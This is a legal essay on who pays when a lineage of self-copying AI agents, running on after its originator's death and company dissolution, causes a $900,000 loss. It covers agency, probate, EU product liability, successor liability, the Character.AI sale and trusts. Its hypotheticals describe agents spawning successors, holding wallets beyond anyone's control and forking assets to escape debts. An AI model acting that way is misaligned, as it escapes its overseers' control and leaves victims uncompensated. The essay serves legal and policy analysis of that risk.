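The stranger who lost $900,000 to D needs an identifiable defendant. Agency law can make one person answer for what another does, estate law lets creditors claim against the property of the dead, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for defective goods. Each offers a way to trace liability from D back towards Mara, but each fails at a different point.

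### If Mara's agents were people

It helps to first imagine A, B and D as human staff. American agency law is mostly case law, and its standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Under the Restatement, an agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent may appoint a subagent to do part of the work only if authorized to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

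Mara launched A through her company, so the company is the principal. An instruction to A to grow the business by whatever lawful means might authorize A to hire B and to let B hire D, but silence about hiring probably would not. If every hire was authorized, D would be the company's agent as well as B's, however long the chain.

Under section 3.07, a human principal's death ends an agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of the death. An outsider who deals with the agent also loses protection once they have notice. A company's agents lose their actual authority when the company ceases to exist or begins a process that will end its existence, unless other law provides otherwise. The section does not require notice in this case. If D were human, D's actual authority would therefore have ended in 2030 at the latest, four years before the loss, even if nobody had told D about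 the dissolution.

Older cases were harsher on outsiders. In *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), New York's highest court treated an agent's act after the principal's death as void, even though the other party had no notice of the death, because "There can be no agent where there is no principal". California later took the opposite course. Its Civil Code, reproduced in Justia's *Termination Of Agency*, binds the heirs to a good-faith transaction if the outsider did not actually know of the death. A Michigan court held in *In re Capuzzi Estate* (2004) that death does not undo what an agent has already finished. A's appointment of B would therefore stand, but B would have no authority for anything it did after the death.

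Apparent authority can last longer. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that an agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal did. According to the American Law Institute (section 3.11), it ends only when the belief stops being reasonable. For example, a print shop that had spent three years filling orders A placed on the company's letterhead could reasonably fill one more in the week after the dissolution.

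The stranger's position is much weaker than the printer's. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a man who bought scrap railcars using an email address at a company called Recovery Express and paid with a cheque for more than $115,000 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because an email address alone did not make it reasonable to think he could commit the company to the purchase. D doesn't have even a company email address, so far as the facts show. Apparent authority also mainly protects people who relied on whom an agent seemed to represent, and the stranger may never have chosen to deal with D.

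If D were human, the stranger could still sue D after D's authority ended, because human agents are liable for their own wrongs whether or not they have a principal. The stranger would lose only the ability to sue the principal, a richer defendant.

### Software as an instrument

The comparison fails for software. In the law school textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, Kleinberger (2011) explains that a machine or program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary, and considers the statutory term "electronic agent" a contradiction. Agency requires two parties who consent to it. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, reasons that only something able to hold rights and owe duties can be a principal or an agent, and that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

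This rule is strict for users. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee was on a "frolic", acting for their own purposes, but a company cannot use that defense for its software, even if the software malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. While Mara's company was running, it could hardly have denied responsibility for A's actions by arguing that A acted independently.

By 2034, though, nobody uses D. B used it, but B was itself an instrument and has shut down. The rule makes a tool's user responsible for it, so when there is no user, nobody is responsible. The rule also makes the law on the end of authority irrelevant, because a tool never had any authority that could end.

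An article in Communications of the ACM argues for giving sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, mainly to protect the people who use and deal with them. That could help a customer of a living principal. In D's case it might leave the stranger worse off, because section 3.07 would then apply. D's authority would have ended with the company in 2030 at the latest, and everything it did later would be unauthorised. The stranger could sue D, which has $60,000, but would lose an argument for holding anyone else liable.

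Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer to treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces, which let one program use another company's service. Section 3.07 could reasonably be added to the list. A payment service could, for example, refuse an agent's requests once its principal's registration had lapsed. Kolt (2026) also finds agency law useful for diagnosis, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. Monitoring also fails when the principal has died, because nobody is left to do it.

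### Risky agents without intentions

Much of the law depends on what a defendant meant to do. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could avoid liability by leaving the act to a program, which has no intentions in the human sense. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. They argue that replacing a human agent with a program should not reduce the care a person owes.

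These "risky agents" are never responsible themselves. People who use a program are responsible for the harm it does, much as principals are for harm done by their agents. Those who design or train it are liable if they are careless, and those who offer it to others must make it reasonably safe. If somebody asks a chatbot for a list of a neighbour's crimes and it invents some, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers had built a defective product, rather than whether the chatbot behaved like a careless journalist.

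They also apply product liability when one program prompts another, which fits B's instructions to D quite well. A court can look at whoever designed B or supplied the model that D runs on, and need not decide what B intended.

Their theory works better when an intention is missing than when a person is. D has no user in 2034, so the theory leaves Mara (as A's designer), the developer of D's model, and D's host, whose duties raise separate questions. Ayres and Balkin describe human beings as "always the real parties in interest". That is easy to accept of a bank's chatbot but harder to accept of D, whose earnings go to no human being, although people built and sold everything D consists of.

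*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses two claims that more closely fit what Mara might have done wrong. Someone who picks an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking other agents, Gabison and Xian think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely. That claim would concern Mara's own conduct between 2027 and 2029, so the stranger could try to bring it against her estate.

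### Claims against Mara's estate

At common law many claims for wrongful acts died with the wrongdoer. Modern statutes let most of them continue against the estate, which is the property a person leaves at death. The stranger would still have to show that Mara herself was careless, because the owner of a company does not normally owe its debts. (Whether the stranger can pursue the dissolved company or Firm F is a matter of successor liability.)

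The Uniform Probate Code is a 1969 model statute on estates. An older count in vLex's *Uniform Probate Code* lists sixteen states that adopted all of it, and others have adopted parts. States change the details, especially the deadlines. For claims that arose before the death, a 1999 text from the Hawaii State Legislature gave creditors four months from the first published notice, or 60 days from a written notice if that was later. Without any notice, they had 18 months from the death. The Michigan Legislature gives creditors three years when the estate has not met the notice requirements.

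The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* set a separate deadline for claims that arise at or after the death. A claimant without a contract with the personal representative (the person administering the estate) has until four months after the claim arises or until the general deadline, whichever is later. The Supreme Judicial Court of Maine (2013) applied an earlier version of this rule to a woman who sought reimbursement for several items after a death.

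So it matters when the stranger's claim arose. Any carelessness occurred by 2029, but the loss came in 2034. Mara's representative could cite the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Evitt-Thorne v. Hiatt* (2018), in which the court treated a claim as arising before a man's death because it already existed then, even though his obligation took effect only when he died. I don't expect that argument to succeed here.

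The Arizona claimant already had a right against a known person, but in 2029 the stranger had lost nothing and had no claim to present.

The other difficulty is that heirs are liable for only a short time. Under Massachusetts's version of the Code, in Justia's *2022 Massachusetts General Laws* (2022), a claimant can recover from them until three years after the death or one year after they received the property, whichever is later. The dead person's creditors lose their claims after one year. There is an exception for fraud. The table applies the Maine and Massachusetts rules to Mara's case, with exact dates added for illustration.

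| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | Mara dies |
| 1 March 2030 | Mara's creditors lose their claims |
| 1 September 2030 | Her heirs receive the estate |
| 1 March 2032 | The last date for recovering from the heirs passes |
| 1 June 2034 | D causes the loss |
| 1 October 2034 | The stranger's time to claim against the estate runs out |

The stranger can still claim against the estate, but it is empty, and the deadline for claiming against the people who received its assets passed more than two years earlier. If nobody had ever opened the estate, *Section 3-108 Uniform Probate Code* (2015) would still allow a representative to be appointed after three years, but that representative could do little beyond confirming the heirs' title, and creditors could not present claims.

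The one remaining possibility is to reopen Mara's settled estate, which the Code lets a court do when more property turns up. C's $300,000 may have belonged to the company, and a dissolved company's remaining property normally goes to its owner, who was Mara. If so, the money might be available for a claim that no earlier deadline had barred. But somebody would have to find C, get control of its wallet and prove where the money came from, all within a few months of the loss.

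Longer deadlines would help people harmed by long-lived agents, but they would leave every family unsure whether it could spend an inheritance. That seems hard to justify when few estates will have this problem.

### Defective software in European law

Product liability avoids some of these difficulties because it does not depend on authority or, in Europe, on carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter commercial service from 9 December 2026. Mara launched A in 2027, so the directive would cover it if she had launched it in the European Union.

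The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble extends this to software accessed through the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, at least on who pays. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume it if the claimant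 shows that it is likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

The stranger's claim may fail because of the type of loss alone. The directive covers only harm suffered by human beings, namely death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. If D wiped a family's private files, the cost of restoring them could qualify. If D's trades set off a fault that cost the stranger $900,000 on the stock market, the stranger could not recover that money under the directive.

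Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates and changes by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. Merely making a change technically possible is not consent. Mara's company could therefore argue that it never agreed to D's new model, although programming A to create successors looks like more than making such a change technically possible.

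This gives originators an awkward incentive to seal an agent's keys and give up the power to update it, because doing so may restore the defence. A court could still hold that a self-copying agent nobody can correct was defective when released, and the preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour supports that reading.

A substantial modification changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, increases an existing one or changes the nature of the hazard. Product safety rules may set their own test. Anyone who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Continuous learning can have the same effect as a deliberate change, and under the preamble the altered system counts as newly supplied on the day the change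 happens.

That date matters because the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market or entered service, or 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to appear. A victim must also sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. For A, launched in 2027, the ten years end in 2037. Each substantial modification starts a new period, so the time limit might never run out for a lineage that keeps changing. The stranger's problem in 2034 is that A's manufacturer dissolved in 2030. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

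### Who manufactured D?

B built D, but B cannot be its manufacturer under the European Union's definition, which covers only natural and legal persons. The definition includes any such person who "has a product designed or manufactured", and a company that directs one agent to build others arguably has them manufactured, even if it never sees them.

That reading works only while the company exists. If B built D in 2028, Mara's company might count as the manufacturer, though it could avoid liability by proving that it never put D into service. If B built the same agent in 2031, the company no longer existed and could not have had it made. Legislators could close the gap by attributing everything an agent builds to the agent's own manufacturer, but in Mara's case that manufacturer is the same dissolved company.

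### The developer of the model as a lasting defendant

The developer of D's model is also a manufacturer, and it may still be in business. Under the European Union's directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If someone fitted the component outside the product manufacturer's control, the victim could still claim from the component's maker under the directive's preamble, provided the component is itself a product. The stranger could then sue the developer without first establishing who manufactured D.

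However, the model itself must be defective. A model that readily breaks into computer networks for anybody who asks might be defective, but one that placed ordinary orders because B told it to probably isn't. The developer also has its own ten-year limit, and it would be exempt if it had released the model as open-source software outside any commercial activity.

There is a respectable case for relying on developers. Gabison and Xian set out the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. Users often cannot tell whether an agent is defective and could not repair it if they knew. The argument is stronger for D, which has no user. A large developer can also spread the cost over millions of customers. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can withdraw a dangerous version from everyone at once.

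Gabison and Xian also explain that providers resist because they cannot foresee how people will use their models and so cannot quantify the risk. Providers and customers usually divide that risk by contract. By 2034, D's provider has no living customer to share it with, and under European law no contract can reduce what the victim may claim.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks AI agents are mostly like other products and need targeted changes to the law instead of a new system. Herbosch notes that many of an agent's benefits go to people who don't pay for it, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm while earning only part of the benefit might keep useful models off the market. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law generally imposes liability without proof of carelessness. That would make it easier to sue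 over a bad model without making its developer liable for everything anyone does with it.

Broader liability could also backfire. If developers had to pay for harm caused by every agent running on a model they operate, they would screen their customers more strictly, and ownerless agents would tend to move to models that anyone can download. The developer of a downloaded model cannot withdraw it and may be a small firm or a group of volunteers, so the agents that are hardest to stop would be running on models whose developers are least able to pay damages.

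It seems fair to hold developers liable for defects in their models for as long as they supply them, including to agents whose originators have died. It is much harder to justify making the developer of a sound model pay for harm because everyone else in the chain has gone. If D's model was sound, the stranger has no good claim against its developer, however much money the developer has.

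## Successor liability: when a buyer or a continuation inherits the blame

Firm F bought A from the liquidator in 2030 and may have profited from it since. If F is solvent, the stranger's lawyer will want to know whether F took on the company's liabilities along with A. Successor liability is the set of rules that make one business liable for the wrongs of another whose assets or operations it took over. American courts developed most of these rules in cases about factories and machines, and they don't fit a lineage of agents very well.

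### The ordinary rule and its four exceptions

F's liability depends largely on what it bought. If it had bought the shares in Mara's company, the company would have kept its debts under a new owner. If the two companies had merged under a merger statute, the combined company would have owed the debts of both. But F bought a single asset, and in American law a buyer of assets does not normally take on the seller's liabilities, even if it buys everything the seller has. The usual justification is that the seller receives a fair price, which its creditors can claim. That helps a supplier with an unpaid invoice but does little for someone whom the seller's product injures years later, after the seller has paid out the money and dissolved.

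Courts recognise four exceptions. The first is assumption, where the buyer agrees to take on the seller's debts, either in the contract or by its conduct. The second is a de facto merger, a sale that has the same effect as a merger. The seller's owners receive shares in the buyer instead of cash, the same people go on running the same business, and the seller soon dissolves. The third is mere continuation, where the buyer is the old company under a new name, usually with the same owners and directors. For example, a builder facing a lawsuit might form a second company, move the vans and customers into it, and let the first one dissolve. The fourth is fraud, where the parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's creditors. A suspiciously low price is often the best evidence of fraud.

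Under any of these exceptions, F can inherit only a liability that the company had. The stranger must therefore show that the company was liable for what D did, perhaps because launching A was careless, and that this liability passed to F. Successor liability is not needed for what A does while F is using it. If A creates a new agent in 2032 and that agent harms somebody, F is liable as A's user.

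### Two wider tests

In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a worker fell from a defective ladder. The manufacturer had sold its plant, designs, inventory, name and goodwill for cash the year before the accident, and had then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders with the same staff and machines, and customers had no sign that the owner had changed. None of the four exceptions applied, but the California Supreme Court held the buyer liable under what lawyers now call the product line test. It reasoned that the purchase had virtually destroyed the worker's remedy against the original manufacturer, that the buyer could spread the cost of such injuries as the manufacturer had, and that a business enjoying the old company's goodwill should also bear the burdens that came with it.

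Michigan had gone further a year earlier, in *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co.* (1976). A company had bought a power press manufacturer's assets for cash and kept the business going, and one of the old manufacturer's presses later badly injured a worker. If the buyer had paid in shares, a court could have found a de facto merger. The Michigan Supreme Court saw no reason why an injured worker's rights should depend on whether the buyer paid in cash or shares, so it stopped requiring common ownership. Under its continuity of enterprise test, courts consider whether the buyer kept the key staff, assets and operations, took on the debts needed to keep the business running, and presented itself as the same business, and whether the seller soon dissolved. In 1999 the court limited the test to cases where the original company is no longer available to sue.

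Most states have rejected both tests. New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington adopted versions of the product line test, while Florida and New York refused to. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law kept to the four traditional exceptions. Critics object that the buyer neither made the product nor profited from selling it, and that a small firm could be ruined by injuries it had no way to prevent. Owners might also break up a healthy business and sell the machines separately, because someone who buys only machines doesn't continue the business and so wouldn't inherit its liability.

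The table applies all six tests to Mara's case, assuming that F paid a fair price in cash. It treats C and D as companies for the sake of argument, although neither is a legal person and so neither can strictly be anyone's successor.

| Test | Firm F | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Only if the sale contract provides for it | No contract | No contract |
| De facto merger | No, because F paid cash | No sale took place | No sale took place |
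| Mere continuation | No, because F has different owners | Plausible if C does the company's old work with its money | Weaker, because B came in between |
| Fraud | No, because the price was fair | Only if someone funded C to keep money from creditors | Only if someone funded D through B for that purpose |
| Product line | Weak, even if F kept A's name and clients | Plausible if C sells the same service | Unnecessary, because D caused the loss itself |
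| Continuity of enterprise | Possible if A was most of the business | Weak, because C never presented itself as the company | Weak, for the same reason |

F's best defence is that it bought one item, not a business. But a company run by one person and one capable agent might have consisted of little besides that agent. A's memory held the know-how, A's accounts held the client list, and clients may have dealt only with A. If F kept A's name and told the clients that nothing would change, its position would look much like that of the firm that bought the ladder factory.

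Even then, the product line test would probably fail. The company's product was whatever A did for its clients, and nobody sold D to anyone. The stranger would have to argue that A's descendants were a line of products sharing a defect, such as wallets that no living person could freeze. The company dissolved because Mara died, not because of anything F did, and D contributed nothing to the goodwill that F acquired. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses. F would therefore probably win, even in California.

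### Suing a dissolved company

A company can usually be sued for a while after it dissolves. Delaware keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for three more years so that people can sue it. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many states have copied, a dissolved company can publish a notice that gives claimants three years, even for claims based on events after the dissolution. A successful claimant can recover from the company's remaining assets, or from its shareholders up to the amount each received. California allows claims against former shareholders for up to four years. Many small businesses are limited liability companies, which are covered by separate statutes with their own deadlines.

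Suppose Mara's company was a corporation that dissolved on 1 May 2030. Delaware's three years would have ended on 1 May 2033, 13 months before D caused the loss, and California's four years would have ended one month before it.

A claimant can have more time if the dissolved company still has property. In *Anderson v. Krafft-Murphy Co.* (2013), Delaware's highest court considered a plastering business that had dissolved in 1999 and still faced asbestos claims about a decade later. The court held that the company's unused insurance was property and that a judge could appoint a receiver to manage it for the claimants, even though the three-year period had passed.

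C's wallet may be a similar asset. If its $300,000 came from Mara's company and the liquidator never distributed it, a receiver could claim it for the company's creditors. That would suit the stranger better than reopening Mara's estate, because a company's creditors are paid before its owner. But the receiver would still have to get control of the wallet, and the stranger would have to prove that the company was liable for D.

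### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company had settled several suits earlier in the year over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. Other private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators are still open, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

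The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names two buyers. Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A firm called Smirks and Pangs would take the app, the brand and the AI models for a bid worth over $32 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cash part of that bid at $24.7 million and identifies the firm's owner as a venture fund run by Octave Advisors of New York. Neither sale is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing on both for 7 and 8 December.

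Smirks and Pangs agreed to take on very few of the claims. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a court notice of 14 November in which the firm accepts "certain specified liabilities, including cure costs", which are the overdue sums on the 55 contracts it would take over. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreement the parties signed two days later. Before the sale can close, the agreement requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions". If the judge grants this, a family whose child a chatbot harmed in 2025 could claim a share of the bankrupt company's money but nothing from the chatbot's new owner. Both documents were written before the auction, while the bid was still $10 million, and the parties may have changed the terms since.

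A bankruptcy court can do this because section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell property free of other people's interests in it. Those people have a claim on the sale price instead. Character Technologies asked in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) to sell free of "all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The federal appeals court that covers Delaware read "interests" broadly in 2003, after American Airlines bought most of the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA. TWA's flight attendants had won travel vouchers in a sex discrimination settlement, and other employees had discrimination complaints pending. The court held that none of them could pursue American, reasoning that they would otherwise collect in full from the buyer while TWA's other creditors shared whatever the sale raised.

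People who had not yet been harmed at the time of the sale are in a stronger position. Grumman Olson, a bankrupt maker of truck bodies, sold its business free and clear in 2003. Five years later a driver was hurt in a truck it had built and sued the buyer. The New York courts held that the sale order did not bar her claim, because she could not have received notice of the sale or objected to it. Likewise, even if F had bought A under a free-and-clear order in 2030, the order probably would not stop the stranger in Mara's case from suing over a loss in 2034. The stranger would still have to satisfy one of the six tests.

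Without a protective order, Smirks and Pangs would be quite exposed under the wider tests. It will run the same models under the same name, and the company has promised existing users access to their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption". Under *Turner*, that counts as presenting the business as a continuation. However, Dupré reports that Disney, the other buyer, has said it will hire most of the workforce, so most of the people who know the models will not work for the models' new owner. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), state attorneys general complained that the only employee Smirks and Pangs would have to hire was the company's top lawyer.

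Forty-two attorneys general objected to the Character.AI sale, partly because the buyer would have no duty to delete users' data on request (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The company's standard sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set in October, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The final deal does exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. By contrast, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that 23andMe, a genetic testing company that also went bankrupt, had told customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that the statement's requirements would bind any purchaser. While still alive, an agent's originator could similarly publish terms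 that any later owner must accept.

A legal problem can also attach to the model itself. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, which may derive from data the company had no right to use. There is some precedent for treating a model as tainted by its training data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a model would not compensate anyone, but it could prevent further harm regardless of who owned the model.

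### What continues when an agent continues

Courts look at owners, staff, products and goodwill because these tend to stay together in an ordinary business. The Character.AI sale has already separated the staff from the product, and an agent's parts are much easier to separate than a company's.

| In a business | Nearest counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Owners | Whoever controls the wallet and receives the earnings |
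| Staff and their know-how | The model and the memory |
| Product | The goal, instructions and tools that shape what it does |
| Goodwill | Its account names, ratings and client list |

Sharing a model or a goal is weak evidence that one agent continues another. Thousands of unrelated agents run on the same commercial model, and a goal such as "earn money by trading" is just as common. Memory is more distinctive, but copying it leaves the original intact and so takes nothing away from people with claims against the original agent.

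If an agent moves its savings to a new agent, its victims have less to collect, because the same money cannot be in two wallets at once. Where the money went is therefore the best guide for the mere continuation and fraud exceptions, which exist to stop debtors from escaping with their assets. The product line test has a different purpose, so it matters more there whether the new agent still has the feature that caused the harm.

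Suppose D causes the loss, then creates a fork, gives it $50,000 and keeps $10,000. D is then like the builder with the second company, and a court should let the stranger collect from both wallets. Suppose instead that D had created the fork in 2033 with $5,000, and the fork had earned another $200,000 on its own before the loss. The fork may have the same fault as D, but it took nothing that the stranger could have claimed, so the traditional exceptions would not make it liable.

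Companies can fork too, and Texas lets a company that divides in two choose which part keeps which debts. Johnson & Johnson used this law in 2021 to put claims over its talcum powder into a new company, which then filed for bankruptcy. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the new company, which Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund, was not in financial distress. An agent could leave its debts with a fork that no one has promised to fund.

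A merger of two agents is an easier case. If D pools its wallet and memory with an unrelated agent that has $400,000, the law of company mergers suggests that the combined agent should owe the debts of both. The stranger could then claim against $460,000, though the other agent's creditors could claim against it too. If the other agent only copies D's memory, it is more like a firm that has hired a rival's former salesman and should owe none of D's debts.

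Moving D to a new model should not affect liability if the memory, wallet and clients stay the same. A company that replaced its entire staff at once would still owe its debts. If switching ended liability, an agent could cancel its debts by choosing a cheaper model. A court deciding who owes a debt does not have to follow philosophical tests of AI identity, which may give other answers.

### Three ways to divide the loss

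Lawmakers could also set the successor tests aside and decide directly how much of a lineage should pay. Under the narrowest rule, only the agent that acted would pay. Another rule would divide the $900,000 loss equally among A, C and D, the agents still running, so each would owe $300,000. F would pay A's share because it owns A. A third rule would make the three jointly liable, so each would owe the full $900,000 until the stranger had been paid in full.

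| Rule | From D | From C | From F | Stranger recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the acting agent pays | $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Equal shares | $60,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $660,000 |
| Joint liability | $60,000 | $300,000 | $540,000 | $900,000 |

These figures assume that F is solvent and that someone can access the wallets. If only the agents' software holds the keys, the stranger recovers nothing under the first rule, $300,000 under equal shares and $900,000 under joint liability, all of it from F. If the wallets are accessible but F has only $100,000, the stranger recovers $460,000 under either equal shares or joint liability. Joint liability gets the stranger more than equal shares only when F has more than $300,000.

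Equal shares are also easy to manipulate, because an owner could reduce its liability by having its agent create children with no money. If the lineage included six more agents with empty wallets, each share would fall to $100,000. F and C would pay $100,000 each, D would pay its $60,000, and the stranger would recover $260,000 instead of $660,000.

The rules also affect what F would pay for A. Suppose F thinks in 2030 that a relative of A has a 10% chance of causing a $900,000 loss. F's expected cost is zero if only the acting agent pays, and $30,000 with equal shares. Under joint liability it is $54,000 if C and D pay what they can, and $90,000 if nobody can reach their wallets. F would lower its offer accordingly, leaving less for the company's creditors and Mara's heirs.

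Some buyers would stay away altogether. Character Technologies' previous banker approached about 28 possible buyers and got one proposal, which didn't lead to a sale, according to a court declaration described in Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). The company's advisers blamed the "litigation and regulatory overhang", though they had a reason to stress the difficulty because they wanted the judge to approve a short auction. Still, once a protected sale was on offer, the price rose from $10 million to $24.7 million in cash, and Faisal reports that the backup bidder offered $22.5 million. Competition between the bidders could explain much of that rise, but the rise is also consistent with buyers paying more if they don't inherit claims.

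Liability can give a buyer a reason to investigate. Suppose F could pay $20,000 for an audit that would trace A's descendants and get the dangerous ones shut down, halving the chance of a loss to 5%. If only the acting agent is liable, F saves nothing. With equal shares it saves $15,000, which is less than the audit costs. Under joint liability it saves between $27,000 and $45,000, so the audit is worth buying. With these figures, only joint liability would lead a self-interested buyer to look for C and D. An audit is worth much less if nobody can stop the agents it finds, although F could still refuse to buy.

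Every rule also gives someone a reason to disown agents. If only the acting agent pays, an owner can hand risky work to a child agent with few assets. Joint liability removes that advantage but makes any connection with the lineage a financial risk. Instead of buying A, F might then buy A's client list and a copy of its memory from the liquidator and start a new agent that it says is unrelated. Businesses have tried to avoid liability in similar ways before. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

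Full joint liability seems too harsh on a buyer like F, which neither controlled D nor profited from it. Lawmakers could cap F's liability at the price it paid for A, unless F knew about the other agents and did nothing. If F had paid $200,000, the stranger would recover $560,000, and F would know before buying that at worst it would pay for A twice. The cap would have to count everything F paid for, including copied memory and client lists, or F could lower it by buying A in pieces.

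## Trusts and foundations: property with no owner but a person in office

Mara's company closed after her death because nobody took over from her. Colleges, hospitals and temples have outlived their founders by centuries, and the law made this possible by creating offices whose holders look after the property and answer for it. When one holder dies, another takes over. For AI agents, the holder would be a steward, a person whose office carries duties for an agent or a lineage and whom others can replace.

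### How a trust works

In a trust, one person owns property but must use it for somebody else's benefit. The settlor provides the property and writes the terms, usually in a trust deed. The trustee becomes the legal owner and must follow the deed. The Seychelles' *Trust Act 2021* (Official Gazette, 2021) defines a beneficiary as anyone entitled to benefit or whom the trustee may choose to benefit. A grandmother might give a bank $200,000 for her grandchildren's education. She can no longer spend the money, the bank may not spend it on itself, and the grandchildren can sue if it does. The deed can also let the trustee decide who gets what. The Global Legal Post's *Cayman Islands* explains that the settlor of such a trust usually writes a letter of wishes to guide the trustee, and can update it later.

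Lawyers say that a trust does not fail for lack of a trustee. If the trustee dies, resigns or refuses the job, the property remains subject to the trust. Somebody named in the deed, the remaining trustees or, as a last resort, a court then chooses a replacement. In the meantime, whoever has legal title, such as the dead trustee's executor, must respect the trust's terms. A company can also be a trustee, which avoids most vacancies. But the rule applies only to an existing trust. Nobody ever put D in trust, so no court would appoint a trustee for D.

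A trust also needs someone who can take the trustee to court. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left property to a bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. The English courts held the trust invalid because benevolence is broader than charity and nobody had the right to make the bishop carry it out. Charitable trusts avoid this problem because the attorney general can enforce them for the public. A trust simply "to keep agent A running" would normally fail in England, since A cannot sue and keeping it running is not a charity.

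### The Cayman enforcer

Some jurisdictions allow trusts for non-charitable purposes if somebody has the job of enforcing them. The Cayman Islands introduced theirs in 1997 as the Special Trusts Alternative Regime (STAR). According to The Global Legal Post, a STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, and the purposes can be anything lawful and not contrary to public policy. Mara could probably have set one up to run A and its descendants safely and to pay for any harm they did.

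In a STAR trust, the enforcer polices the trustee. A beneficiary has no standing to enforce the trust and no enforceable right to its property, under the statute quoted in Ogier's *The role of enforcer* (2023). The enforcer can inspect the trust's documents, sue the trustee and recover misused property from third parties, and has a duty to act responsibly unless the deed provides otherwise.

*In the matter of AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024), a decision of the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, concerns a STAR trust that held shares. The trust deed required the trustee to exercise its shareholder rights as the enforcer instructed in writing. The enforcer wanted the court to approve a "momentous" instruction, and counsel knew of no published judgment on such a request. The judge asked whether the enforcer had the power to give the instruction, honestly believed it served the trust's purposes,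 had reached a conclusion that a reasonable enforcer could reach, and was free of any disqualifying conflict of interest. He was satisfied on all four points and approved the instruction. The steward of an AI agent could use a similar procedure before moving the agent to a new model or switching it off permanently.

Critics doubt that enforcers do much. Mondaq attributes their doubts to a limited understanding of STAR trusts and points out that the trustees must include a licensed Cayman trust company. That explanation seems too generous, because the settlor often picks the enforcer, who may be a friend or an adviser with little wish to sue. The stranger who lost $900,000 could not make the enforcer act and would have to sue the trustee instead.

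### Swiss foundations

Many countries outside the common-law world use foundations where an English lawyer would use a trust. A foundation is a legal person with property and a purpose but no owners or members. Because it is a legal person, a victim can sue the foundation itself. The Swiss rules cover in some detail what happens when the people in charge disappear.

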